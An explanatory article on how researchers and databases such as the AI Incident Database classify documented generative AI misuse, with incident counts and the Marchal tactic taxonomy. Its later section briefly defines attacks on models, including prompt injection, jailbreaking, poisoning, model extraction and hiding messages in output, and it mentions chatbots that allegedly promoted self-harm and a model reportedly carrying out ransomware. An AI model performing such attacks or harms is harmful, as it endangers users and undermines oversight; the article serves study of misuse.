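# Taxonomies of documented generative AI misuse and their use in setting rules

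## What counts as misuse of generative AI, and what is a taxonomy of it for?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Most people use it for ordinary work, but some use it to defraud, harass or mislead others, and some attack the systems themselves, for instance by tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Researchers, the operators of public databases and the companies that build the models collect reports of such misuse and sort them with taxonomies, which are sets of defined categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Which cases a taxonomy includes depends on how its makers distinguish misuse from other harms caused by AI.

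### Misuse and malfunction

In May 2026 a man called a woman in Martinez, California, told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. The woman followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She then called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the call as part of a growing trade in cloned voices.

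A Munich court found that the AI-generated summaries Google shows with its search results had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, a ruling that Google contests (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A Canadian musician claimed that one of these summaries had wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender, and he has since ended his lawsuit (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*).

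False statements of this kind can do serious damage, and a court may hold a company liable for them, but nobody set out to produce them. They arise because language models learn which words tend to go together. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that has read only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". It may well rate "Leila owns a cat" as likely. Engineers call such an invention a hallucination. The kidnapping call was misuse because a person chose to deceive.

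*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw and Google.org, gives a definition with which many later catalogues can be compared. It defines misuse as any deliberate use of generative AI, by a person or an organisation, to "facilitate, augment or execute actions that may cause downstream harm". The definition also covers attacks on the AI systems themselves. It excludes accidents, as well as harm from a system's own limitations, such as invented facts or biased output, when no human actor is discernible.

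They adapted this from Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022), who distinguished malicious *use* of AI from malicious *abuse* of it. Malicious use includes social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. Malicious abuse exploits weaknesses in an AI system, for example to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data.

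Under the 2024 wording, a case can count as misuse even if AI does only part of the job. The man who shouted orders at the woman in Martinez, for example, could have been using his own voice. The word "deliberate" in the definition describes the use, not the harm. Earlier definitions were narrower on this point. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) required an intention to compromise someone's security, and Weidinger and colleagues wrote of actors who intentionally cause harm. Marchal and colleagues require only that someone uses the tool on purpose and that harm may follow.

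### Cases at the edge

That broader scope includes conduct that many people would hesitate to call misuse. Consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff used generative AI to fabricate favourable news stories for her campaign website. Staff of an Argentine presidential candidate used it to make images of him as a soldier in battle. Marchal and colleagues include both, reasoning that political material without proper disclosure can mislead voters. The fake news stories are more troubling, because readers can easily take them for real ones, whereas an image of a politician as a heroic soldier looks like propaganda even without a label.

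One way to separate them is to ask whether the campaign hid its use of AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of political content in Taiwan and India, sorts its cases partly on this basis and uses the word "deepfake" only for derogatory portrayals that conceal the use of AI. The Philadelphia stories concealed it but flattered their subject, so a catalogue limited to deepfakes would miss them.

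Mass-produced junk is even harder to classify. Private individuals and small companies use AI to produce poor articles, guidebooks and product listings in bulk, hoping for sales or advertising revenue. Each item does little harm on its own, and the people making them often break no rule of the tool they use. Marchal and colleagues still worry that the combined volume forces readers to check everything and may leave them trusting nothing. *Generative Propaganda* treats such "AI slop" separately from portrayals of candidates.

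Research demonstrations are plainly attacks on AI systems, but their purpose is usually to show the makers a weakness. Researchers have planted false memories in a chatbot and extracted training data from a commercial model. Such work counts as misuse because the half of the definition that covers attacks doesn't require harm. Most of the attacks on AI systems in Marchal and colleagues' collection were of this sort, so anyone who wants to know what criminals do needs to exclude them first. Artists also use a tool called Nightshade to make invisible changes to their pictures, meant to spoil any model that trains on them. Whether that is an attack or self-defence depends on what one thinks of training on the pictures.

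Taxonomies also differ on whether careless use counts as misuse. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) separates malicious use from "improper use", and in one of its scenarios a user copies AI output into filings without checking it. The user is at fault but neither wanted nor noticed the errors that cause the damage. Marchal and colleagues would probably leave this case out because they exclude accidents, although it involves a discernible person and their wording does not quite settle the question. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, defines misuse much more broadly, as use for any unintended, unethical or malicious purpose. He includes "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval.

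A broad definition of misuse does little damage in a research collection if the researchers label the cases well enough for others to filter them. It is a much worse basis for a ban, because a developer who prohibited every deliberate use that "may cause" harm would prohibit a lot of satire, advertising and security research.

### Incident, hazard, risk and harm

Catalogues also differ in what they count. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines a harm as an outcome that is bad for people and their interests, and measures a risk by the likelihood and size of the harm. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system was involved in harm, though each database sets its own criteria. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Some authors draw nearly the same distinction using the terms realised and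 unrealised harm.

Voice cloning illustrates the four terms. In 2025 the magazine and testing organisation Consumer Reports tried six cloning products. Four of them, Arshad reports, let the testers easily copy a voice from public recordings, and asked only that the user tick a box claiming the right to do so. These products are a hazard, the call to the woman in Martinez was an incident, and her lost $5,400 and five hours of terror were the harm. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often such calls reach people and how much they cost, which a collection of incidents cannot show, however large it is. A population survey comes nearer. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025, and 12% of the scams in their survey involved AI or a deepfake. The true share may be higher, since victims do not always realise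 that they heard a machine.

The choice of unit also affects borderline cases. Li and colleagues drew on two databases that treat an incident as a single event, and they point out that harm that builds up slowly seldom appears there. A flood of worthless books, for example, would probably be left out.

### What a taxonomy can sort by

Once a case is in the collection, someone has to decide which of its features to record. The table lists the main options, with the kidnapping call and the Munich summaries as examples.

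| Feature | Question | Kidnapping call | Munich summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | What did the misuser do with the AI? | Impersonated a real person | No misuser |
| Aim | What did the misuser want? | Money | No misuser |
| Actor | Who did it? | Unknown scammers | No misuser |
| Harm | What damage followed? | Lost money, fear | False association with scams |
| Victim | Who suffered it? | The mother; also the daughter, whose voice they copied | Two publishers |
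| Failure mode | What technical or human problem led to it? | Malicious use | Hallucination |

The gaps in the last column explain a difference between the two largest studies named so far. Marchal and colleagues sort by tactic, which leaves no place for an event without a misuser. Li and colleagues sort by harm, victim and failure mode. "Malicious use" is only one of their failure modes, alongside hallucination and others, so their collection can include events with or without a misuser.

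These features need to be kept separate because they vary independently. A cloned voice can be used for fraud, a political smear or a parody, and a fraudster can use a cloned voice, a fake document or a fake company website. Marchal and colleagues therefore record tactic and goal separately, and use "strategy" for recurring combinations of goals, tactics, tools and targets. Studies can still use similar terms for different things. Marchal and colleagues treat impersonation as a tactic, but Li and colleagues list "Impersonation/identity theft" as a harm, so adding the two counts together would be meaningless.

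The aim is probably the hardest of these features to establish. Marchal and colleagues inferred it from the context in news reports and call the result "an educated guess". The AI system often has no better evidence. Weidinger and colleagues observed that a humorist and a swindler can use identical words to request an email in the voice of a famous journalist.

### Foreseen misuse and documented misuse

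The first taxonomies in this field had few cases to sort. Brundage and colleagues began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, where specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism considered what attackers might do. They grouped the threats under digital, physical and political security and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They illustrated the threats with short fictional scenarios, including one in which a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb enters a ministry among the ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister.

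Brundage and colleagues warned that these scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and the warning was fair, though some of what they described did happen. They expected criminals to use synthetic speech for impersonation, and thought that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In 2024, fraudsters impersonated the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup and his colleagues on a video call, and a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million. But readers of the 2018 report had no way to tell from it that they should prepare for fake video calls before exploding robots.

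In a 2021 report, Weidinger's group at DeepMind tried to mark this difference by labelling each of 21 language model risks, grouped into six areas, as "observed" or "anticipated". They labelled false information as observed, but all four malicious uses as only anticipated: cheaper disinformation, fraud and targeted manipulation, harmful computer code, and illegitimate surveillance or censorship. The labels involved some judgement, since the same report mentions a student whose fake blog post, written with GPT-3, had reached the top of the site Hacker News.

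Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) explain how they compiled the list in a revised version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. They held workshops among DeepMind researchers to identify possible dangers, then searched the literature for gaps. They called a risk "anticipated" if nobody had yet observed it in language models but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention, and they expected more of these risks to be observed over time.

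A taxonomy based on foresight, unlike one based on collected cases, can cover a misuse before anyone is harmed. It can also cover an attack so rare or so destructive that waiting for examples would be reckless. But it can't show how common each misuse is, and it includes only what its authors thought to look for. Both Weidinger papers set aside risks that depend on combining language with images or other media, so their malicious uses include no category for sexual images of people who did not consent. Marchal and colleagues later found such images often enough to treat them as a separate tactic.

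Documented cases show that a form of misuse happens and give some idea of who does it and how. But they leave out attacks that nobody has tried or noticed. They also date quickly. The collection by Marchal and colleagues stops in March 2024, so it doesn't cover what people did with later models.

In practice, researchers combine the two methods. Marchal and colleagues took their first categories from the literature on malicious use and changed them as they read news reports. Li and colleagues started from existing lists of harms and had to add one missing from their review of earlier work, the overburdening of ecosystems. I expect inherited categories also have some influence on how people code cases, since coders will most easily notice what fits those categories.

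Usage policies, automated enforcement and laws can all draw on a taxonomy of misuse. In a usage policy, a developer sets binding terms on what customers may not do with its models. Automated enforcement applies those terms using classifiers, which are models that sort requests, outputs or accounts into permitted and forbidden kinds. Laws can prohibit certain uses, or require companies to assess the dangers of their systems and report serious incidents to an authority.

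## Where do the documented cases come from?

On 2 September 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that prosecutors in Taipei had indicted 57 people over a romance scam. The group had allegedly built up dating-app profiles since 2022, used voice-cloning software and taken at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 people. In mid-November the story appeared as Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms involving AI. Many cases in this field pass in a similar way from a victim or prosecutor to a journalist, and then to whoever maintains the collection.

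### From news story to numbered entry

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs AIID, which opened in 2020. AIID was modelled partly on the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software weakness its own number so that people can refer to it unambiguously. Anyone can submit a report through a form on AIID's website, and editors review the submissions. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, thank 96 named submitters for more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. The editors also search for cases themselves.

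An editor first decides whether a story describes an incident, which AIID defines as an "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because an allegation is enough, AIID could add the Taipei case on the basis of an indictment, before any trial. "Near harm" covers events that did no damage only because something intervened. In 2025, for example, fraudsters reportedly used live deepfakes of DNB Bank's chief executive and finance chief in a video meeting to push for a multi-million-dollar transfer, but the bank stopped them (Incident 1246). AIID files hazards separately as "issues".

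AIID mostly excludes political satire, but its editors do record synthetic media that could plausibly erode trust in real evidence, especially when an institution spreads it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), AIID's regular summary of new entries, gives the example of a photograph of a protester's arrest that the White House allegedly shared after someone had altered it to show her crying.

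The editor must also check whether AIID already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the story to the existing entry as another report, and otherwise gives it a new incident number. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, AIID held over 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents, about four per incident.

Each published entry has a title, usually a date, and the names of those who allegedly developed the system, deployed it or suffered the harm. Titles often include "reportedly" or "purportedly" because editors work from press articles, legal allegations and other public documents, and can seldom check whether a voice or video came from an AI system. Paeth and colleagues point out that better access would not always help, since the logs may be gone and nobody can rerun the event without the AI to see whether the harm would still have happened. Editors may revise a title later. Outside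 researchers also add their own classifications. Some do this by hand, while MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models.

The Taiwanese story appeared on AIID's front page about ten weeks after the news agency published it. The next number, Incident 1825, was assigned to a self-driving bus crash into a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, that had happened less than a week before. The numbers therefore follow the order in which editors processed the cases, which can differ greatly from the order of events.

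### What counts as one incident

Each incident adds one to the total, however many victims it has. Incident 1824, with more than 20,000 alleged victims, therefore counts the same as Incident 1505, the fake kidnapping call to the mother in Martinez, which affected one family.

Paeth and colleagues describe this as a choice between recording all the harm as one incident and recording each victim's experience as a separate incident. Neither approach suits every case. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, attracted enough reporting for its own entry, but other entries cover whole Russian disinformation campaigns because journalists had not described the individual fakes separately. AIID's editors have also proposed recording "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already recorded.

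A single fraud can have several entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), as the Quantum AI investment scam shows. According to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the scam began around 2020 and has used synthetic endorsements and fake news sites in many countries. The database's editors made Incident 1236 the central entry for the whole network, and an AIID listing shows 28 reports attached to it. But a deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, which Atherton treats as part of the same network, has its own number. So do later "Quantum AI" promotions that used the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest and Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin. A count of entries will therefore include parts of this fraud more than once. AIID also dates Incident 1236 to 1 January 2020, so a chart by year would place the central entry in 2020 regardless of the network's later activity.

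Some misuse seems too large to call an "incident." One entry from early 2025 covers more than 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted self-harm and disordered eating, and AI Incident Database editors acknowledged having difficulty tracking harms on this scale.

### Two other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor automatically collects news in several languages from a service called Event Registry and groups articles about the same event. Software then sorts each event into one of five classes: incident, hazard, complementary information, beneficial use or unrelated. Readers can see the AI-generated reasons for these classifications. In one case, the software classed the funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because harm was plausible but nobody had reported any yet.

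Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University, uses both collections. The table compares them.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Responsible AI Collaborative | OECD |
| Selection | Human editors, from submissions and their own searches | Software, from news reports |
| Definition of an incident | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to harm |
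| Harms covered | People, property, environment | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities, environment |
| Unit | An event, or a linked series of events, with one or more reports | An event with one or more news articles |
| Size | Numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |

The same case can count as an incident under one definition but not another. AIID counts the failed attempt on DNB Bank as an incident, but it is probably a hazard under the OECD's wording because the bank lost nothing. But the OECD counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as harm in themselves, so a fake sexual image could qualify as an incident even if the victim lost no money and suffered no injury.

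The monitor is far larger than AIID. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than AIID logged in all of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In the same report, Stanford HAI rates AIID's records as higher in quality because people check them, but finds them slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

More entries do not mean a more detailed count, however. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) is a single entry covering a year of cryptocurrency fraud around the world. Its AI-generated summary gives a 1,400% rise in cases and $14 billion in losses. The monitor's total also varies. One view in September 2026 showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, and another showed about 17,048 (OECD, 2025). The OECD asks readers not to treat anything in the monitor as its official view.

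People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which extends to disputes and to automated systems that many people would not call AI. Researchers use it, like AIID, as raw material. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) uses 202 of its privacy and ethics incidents to build a taxonomy of what went wrong and at what stage of a system's life. Researchers studying misuse need to filter either collection first, since AIID also includes malfunctions, such as the search summary about Ashley MacIsaac.

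### Why 2025 has two totals

In early 2026 several news sites reported that there had been 346 AI incidents in 2025. TechRound credits the figure to Cybernews, a cybersecurity publication, which sorted AIID's entries for the year by type. Cybernews found 179 incidents with fake audio, video or images and 132 frauds. Since 107 incidents were both, the two groups make up 204 of the 346. A further group of 37 involved violent or unsafe content, including dangerous advice from chatbots about self-harm. Most entries named no AI product. Among those that did, ChatGPT came up most often, with 35 cases.

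Stanford HAI, which also took its figure from AIID, reports 362 incidents for 2025, compared with 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 in every year before 2022. The most likely explanation for the gap of 16 between its count and Cybernews's is that they date from different days. Voice&Data reported Cybernews's figures in January, and AIID's editors kept adding incidents from 2025 after that. According to a footnote in the Stanford report, AIID's totals for past years keep changing.

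Both figures are almost certainly too low by now. Editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 37 of them are dated 2025, which would bring that year's total to about 400. Editors have had less time to add entries for a year that has just ended, so comparing it with an older year understates the more recent one.

The share of deepfakes is less certain than the total. In July 2025 The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) counted 190 deepfake incidents in all of AIID, or 17.2% of entries since 2014, and put the share since the start of 2023 at almost a third. Cybernews counted 179 in 2025 alone, or 52% of that year's incidents. Editors added many deepfake scams in the second half of 2025, but the size of the jump suggests that the two counts also used different definitions. Cybernews included every kind of fake audio, video and image, while The National described deepfakes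 as putting one person's face or voice onto another's.

### What the editors were adding

AIID grew at a fairly even pace for most of 2025. Editors added more than 80 entries in April and May, more than 60 in June and July, and 101 from August to October. They added 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, then 148 from May to July 2026 and about 210 from August to mid-November. Some of that increase must reflect more harm, or more news about it, but some comes from the editors' own searches.

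Atherton's summaries show deepfake fraud becoming a routine business. In spring 2025, Atherton (2025) described deepfake scams as intensifying. By the autumn he was recording networks that bought ordinary advertising space for fake videos of politicians and celebrities, and by February 2026 he was calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". In these scams, an advert shows a familiar person endorsing an investment, and anyone who clicks is put in touch with a salesman who asks for a money transfer. The people impersonated vary by country. In Albania, Kosovo and Croatia, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes local doctors and journalists apparently endorsing creams and blood-pressure remedies. In Florida, scammers sent two families purportedly AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs and asked for money for the vet.

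For two quarters of 2026 Atherton also counted the new entries by theme. The table joins a few of his smaller groups.

| Theme | February–April | May–July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation for profit | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Sexual images and sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Errors in legal, official and press documents | 10 | 19 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
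| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| Robots, vehicles and medical devices | 7 | 18 |
| Public authorities, jobs, pricing and gambling | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

The top three rows, which consist mostly of misuse, make up 45% of the new entries in the first quarter and 43% in the second. These percentages only roughly measure misuse, because Atherton grouped the cases by subject, not by intent to deceive. His political group for May to July includes two cases where chatbots wrongly told people that genuine images from the Iran war were fake or came from elsewhere. Many of the document errors come from lawyers who filed invented citations without checking them, the kind of careless use that taxonomies disagree about. Some of the cybersecurity cases are plainly misuse, such as a ransomware attack that a language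 model reportedly carried out.

Political cases rose between the two quarters because 14 of the 25 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Without those entries, the political group would have shrunk to 11. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, so he read the local press more closely and worked backwards through earlier cases that the foreign media had missed. He warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. The search was still worth doing, since the cases did happen and an English-language search would probably never have found them, but it means that one editor can change the make-up of the database in a few weeks.

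### Sources beyond the incident databases

Researchers who need cases for a single study often collect their own. They search news archives by keyword or use social listening tools, which track what people publish online about a subject. Others build a database, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, for one kind of harm, so that coders who know the field can record details that a general collection would skip.

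Court records are especially useful for studying misuse because a charge sheet or judgment often names a person, gives dates and deals with intent, which leaves coders less to guess. AIID contains two cases against men who allegedly published AI-generated pornography in breach of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against sharing intimate images without consent. A separate Database of AI Litigation collects lawsuits. But a criminal case needs a suspect, and people who run scams from abroad are seldom caught.

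Hotlines receive reports from victims who would never talk to a journalist, but outsiders can rarely read the individual reports. Organisations can describe AI incidents privately through confidential sharing schemes, such as the one run by MITRE, the American non-profit behind the CVE list. A company that might hide an attack from the press may be willing to share it this way, but nobody outside the scheme can check the cases or compare them with AIID's. AI developers also keep private records of their investigations into customers' accounts, and publish parts of them.

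Surveys give some sense of how many incidents organisations don't disclose publicly. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey counted malfunctions as incidents, so it doesn't show how many involved misuse. It also had no respondents in China.

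### Half a million Reddit posts

Researchers can also collect cases from social media, without relying on the press. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They removed very short posts and used a language model to select those that described harm from AI, which left 575,000. The model then extracted the main ideas from these posts, merged similar ones and arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Unlike the coders in most such projects, it did not start from an existing taxonomy. Finally, it assigned each post to every category that clearly fitted.

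Rowe and colleagues checked each stage by hand. In a sample of 50 posts that the model had kept, 35 were about AI harm, which suggests that some 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't belong there. The team deliberately chose a loose filter to avoid losing unusual complaints. In a sample of 50 posts that the model had rejected, it was wrong about one. Because the model rejected millions of posts, that error rate could mean it wrongly rejected as many as 100,000. The final labels were more accurate, with 89% correct in a sample of 60 posts, though the two human checkers agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

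Most of the posts have nothing to do with misuse. The largest category by far is user frustration, which applies to 45% of them, followed by hallucinations and other errors at 16% and psychological distress at 14%. Five subcategories plainly describe misuse:

| Subcategory | Posts |
|---|---|
| Financial fraud, scams and impersonation | 16,076 |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media abuse | 14,929 |
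| Prompt injection and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) | 3,493 |
| AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks | 2,930 |
| Political disinformation and propaganda | 2,087 |

These subcategories add up to 39,515 tags, which cover at most 7% of the collection because one post can have several tags. Other subcategories, such as predatory lending, probably contain some misuse too. In Cybernews's count of AIID entries for 2025, fraud alone made up 38%.

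This large difference has more to do with who is writing than with what AI does to people. More than 70% of the Reddit posts are about harm to the author, and far more people have wasted time on a faulty chatbot than have lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam. Newspapers have little reason to report on the faulty chatbot. The sources also differ on deepfakes. Fake celebrities selling investments are common in AIID's entries, while the Reddit posts are mainly about sexual images. Some of those posts come from people who were targeted after a widely used AI tool let its users digitally undress people in photographs and post the results publicly.

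Reddit is also a faster source, and Rowe and colleagues could see the reaction to a change in a popular chatbot within days. But they counted posts rather than events, so a single scandal can produce thousands of entries, and a post may express fear of something that hasn't happened. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male, more often American and better educated than the general population, so elderly victims of voice-cloning scams are unlikely to be among them.

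## How was a taxonomy of tactics built from about 200 news reports?

When Marchal and colleagues published their study in June 2024, public databases held many AI incidents. But these databases covered all kinds of AI and focused on the damage, while the team at Google wanted to know what people did with generative tools. Their taxonomy was an early attempt to cover all misuse of these tools based on real cases. Four months earlier, *Not My Voice!* (2024) had also used real incidents, but only for software that generates speech. It sorted harms by whether people are the subject of a synthetic voice, interact with it, suffer because of it or cannot use it.

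### From search terms to 191 cases

The team first drew up a list of tactics from academic papers and other reports on malicious uses of AI. They then collected news with a proprietary social listening tool, which gathered material from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and newspapers. They also searched by hand for articles from 1 January 2023 to 5 March 2024, pairing the names of AI models and terms such as "deepfake" with words such as "victim", "fake" and "harass". After they removed duplicates and anything outside their definition of misuse, 191 cases remained.

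Two of the authors independently read each report and noted the tactics in it. They changed the categories as new patterns appeared and settled every disagreement through discussion. When a report gave enough information, they also recorded who was responsible, their goal and their target.

This is a sensible way to start on a new subject, because nobody could have written a complete codebook in advance. But outsiders can check little of the work. They can't repeat the search that depends on a proprietary tool, and Marchal and colleagues don't report how often the two readers disagreed. The published search terms are English words and product names, so the manual search probably found little in other languages.

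Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items two coders agree on and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Under the procedure in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a codebook for fraud by AI impersonation, coders work independently, calculate kappa and settle their disagreements before fixing the final codes.

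A "case" in this collection is a news report with at least one example of misuse, so it may cover many events. An article about the growing popularity of "nudify" apps, which alter ordinary photographs to make people appear naked, counts as one case, and so does an article about a single fake picture.

### Ten ways to exploit a working system

The taxonomy has two branches. In the first, people exploit what a system does well, such as writing fluent text or copying a voice. In the second, they attack the system itself. The table shows the ten tactics in the first branch and how many times the coders tagged a case with each one. A case can have several tags.

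| Group | Tactic | What the misuser does | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | Impersonation | Takes on a real person's identity and acts as them | 55 |
| | Sockpuppeting | Creates invented people or accounts | 31 |
| | Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material with an adult's likeness | 22 |
| | Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's features | 20 |
| | Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material of children | 9 |
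| Things other than people | Falsification | Fabricates evidence, documents or events | 29 |
| | Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | 11 |
| | Counterfeit | Imitates a work or brand and passes it off as real | 3 |
| Use of the output | Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies content and activity | 34 |
| | Targeting and personalisation | Tailors the output to particular people | 5 |

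Marchal and colleagues separate the tactics that involve human likeness by whether the output shows a real or an invented person, whether it is static or interacts in real time, and how the misuser uses it. Robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden, apparently to keep voters at home, are impersonation. Photographs of protesting Indian wrestlers in detention, altered to show them smiling, are appropriated likeness, because they show real people but weren't used to act on their behalf. The fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit are sockpuppets, because the people they presented were invented.

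The second question is hard to apply consistently. The study treats cloned voices of celebrities making abusive statements as impersonation, but cloned voices of content creators reading out their own addresses as appropriated likeness, although both are recordings. Cases involving dead people are also hard to classify. A synthetic recording of a shooting victim pleading for gun reform counts as impersonation, while a synthetic video of a dead person describing how they died counts as sockpuppeting, a category meant for invented people. These choices affect any comparison between the tactics within the human likeness group, but not the group's total of 137 of the study's 249 tags.

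Sexual images could fit under impersonation, appropriated likeness or sockpuppeting, but Marchal and colleagues give them their own categories because they can do exceptional damage and companies generally forbid them regardless of use. A cloned politician's voice may be satire or fraud depending on its use, but no use makes a sexual image of a child acceptable. Separate categories for adults and children are also sensible, since the images of adults are wrongful because the adults did not consent, whereas children cannot consent. One case can still have both tags, as when school bullies make naked pictures of other pupils.

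Separate categories also make it easier to see why people produce these images. Of the 22 tags for adult imagery, 11 belong to cases where the main aim was profit and eight to cases where it was harassment. Measures aimed only at school bullies would not affect the sellers, who mostly offered sexual videos of celebrities or charged customers to "undress" someone in a photograph.

The nine tags for child abuse material are a poor measure of its extent. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the CyberTipline, a reporting line run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Several reports may concern the same material, but that can't explain the gap between nine tags and thousands of reports.

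### Attacks on the systems themselves

The second branch covers attacks on models and their data. Marchal and colleagues mention eight tactics in their text but list nine in their table.

Three of these use the attacker's input to the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker manipulates the text instructions, exploiting the model's inability to separate its operator's instructions from a user's text. An adversarial input contains small changes, often invisible to people, that lead the model into an error. In a well-known example, a model labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon after small changes to its pixels. Jailbreaking aims to remove a model's safety restrictions altogether.

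Attackers can also repurpose a model in ways its developer did not intend (model diversion), obtain its internal design or settings (model extraction) or hide messages in its output (steganography). The last three tactics concern training data. Poisoning corrupts it, privacy compromise reveals personal information in it, and data exfiltration takes the data itself.

These nine tactics account for only 30 of the 249 tags, including 11 for prompt injection. Of the 30, 28 come from cases that the coders classed as research. The other two come from real-world attacks: the artists' tool Nightshade and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that lets users generate uncensored content.

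The research label is not always convincing, however. The table of goals puts both privacy tags under research, but the study's example of privacy compromise is a leak that led Samsung to ban ChatGPT on company devices. Marchal and colleagues also warn that real attacks may go unpublicized. Google (2026) has since reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract its models.

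### What the misusers wanted

The study assigned each case one primary goal, even if the person behind it seemed to have several. It defines 16 goals, but no cases in the results are tagged with surveillance or market manipulation. The table lists the other 14. For readers mainly interested in harmful use, it also gives shares that exclude research.

| Goal | Tags | Share of all 249 tags | Share without research |
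|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 21.2% |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Reach | 9 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Other or unclear | 25 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Most of the political cases used emotional synthetic images of divisive subjects. Party staff and state-sponsored groups circulated pictures of urban decay and homelessness. Others faked "leaked" recordings, or made a politician look older to suggest unfitness for office. In one fake broadcast, Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law after a Ukrainian advance into Russia.

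The profit category is more mixed. It includes content farms, which produce cheap articles and books in bulk, the trade in sexual images, and "shirking", the study's term for generating fake documents, such as legal filings, to avoid doing the work. The study therefore includes at least some of the AI-written court papers that taxonomies disagree about, even though it excludes accidents.

Scams relied heavily on trust in real people. Impersonation accounts for 22 of their 45 tags, including fake celebrity adverts for fraudulent investments and calls from supposed relatives or senior colleagues. Of the 16 harassment tags, 12 were for sexual imagery of adults or children, and all the targets of the intimate images were women or girls. The "reach" category covers attempts to spread a message or brand as widely as possible, such as the TikTok videos that gave voices to dead or missing children.

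Few of these cases required technical skill. Impersonation, forgery and invented personas are much older than generative AI, but it has made them cheaper and let more people use them.

### Why 27% of tags is not 27% of cases

Marchal and colleagues describe opinion manipulation as the goal of 27% of "all reported cases". The figure comes from dividing 66 by 249, but both numbers count tactic tags rather than cases. The researchers correctly label them as tactics per goal in the table's caption. Dividing 66 by the 191 cases would not correct the error, because a case can have more than one tag. A campaign with fake accounts and automated posting adds two tags to its goal, while a fraud with one cloned voice adds one.

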